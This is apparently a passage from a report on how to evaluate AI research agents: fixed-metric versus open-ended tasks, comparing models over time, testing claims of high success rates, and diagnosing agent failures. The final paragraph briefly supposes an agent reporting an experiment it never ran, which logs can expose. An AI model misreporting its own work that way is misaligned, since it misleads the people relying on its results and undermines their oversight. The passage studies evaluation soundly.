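A narrower version of the argument holds. Graders are unlikely to agree on a borderline result unless they share a standard. If they are judging whether the result matters, nobody can write that standard in advance without knowing roughly what form success will take. Evaluators can let the agent choose its method, and often how to measure its progress, without making scores less reliable. Scores usually become less reliable when the agent also decides what would count as an answer, and less reliable still when it chooses the question.

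#### Tracking models over time

Fixed-metric tasks are the best choice for comparing successive models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR could express the difference between the models in hours only because both groups had the same task and the same measure. The pilot covers one task and measures people working with AI, so the ratio may not hold for other research or for agents working alone.

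More open evaluations are poorly suited to comparing results. Kapoor and colleagues say that open-world evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because differences between runs may exceed differences between agents. Evaluations that use the internet also become easier to pass by looking things up as more information appears online, so results from one year aren't comparable with those from the next.

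Even a fixed metric can hide progress if results are reduced to success or failure. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes MLAgentBench, which usually counts an attempt as a success only if it improves the metric by 10%. Under such a threshold, going from a 2% to a 9% improvement would not change the success rate, so the underlying scores are more useful for tracking progress.

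#### Testing a claim of automation

An evaluation should be as open-ended as the claim it tests requires. If a company says that its agents can invent new training techniques, a fixed-goal task is enough. Owen and Bye tested roughly this claim with InnovationEval. If the company says that agents can take over whole research projects, the test needs at least an open question. Shadow evaluations can be repeated for new models with new unpublished papers, so the questions don't have to become stale.

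Evaluators can test a claim of a high success rate with fairly few attempts. If agents produced acceptable papers 90% of the time, the chance of two failures in a row would be 1%. If the claimed rate were 50%, that chance would be 25%, and evaluators would need to see five failures in a row before the probability fell below 5%. Grading errors weaken this kind of test. If graders wrongly rejected one in five acceptable papers, an agent with a true success rate of 90% would appear to fail 28% of the time. The chance of two failures in a row would then be 8%, above the usual 5% threshold.

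#### Finding weaknesses

Open questions and self-directed tasks are most useful for finding out what agents do badly, because agents can show poor judgment only in decisions they get to make. Fei and colleagues argue that scores for final results can rank systems but can't diagnose their failures. They traced the failures in AutoResearchEval mainly to one weakness. The agents did not reliably check their output against their findings, revise it when it failed the check, or question their overall approach.

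The same failures appeared with all eight combinations of model and scaffold, and Fei and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the models. The evidence is limited, because no model ran in more than one scaffold and six of the eight ran in Claude Code. Testing the same model in several scaffolds would give stronger evidence.

Unreliable scores do less harm here than in a ranking. If an agent reports an experiment that it never ran, other people can confirm this from the logs even if they disagree about the paper's overall grade. But the logs of a long project can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and a search may miss important errors. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the logs so that other researchers can look for what the evaluators missed.
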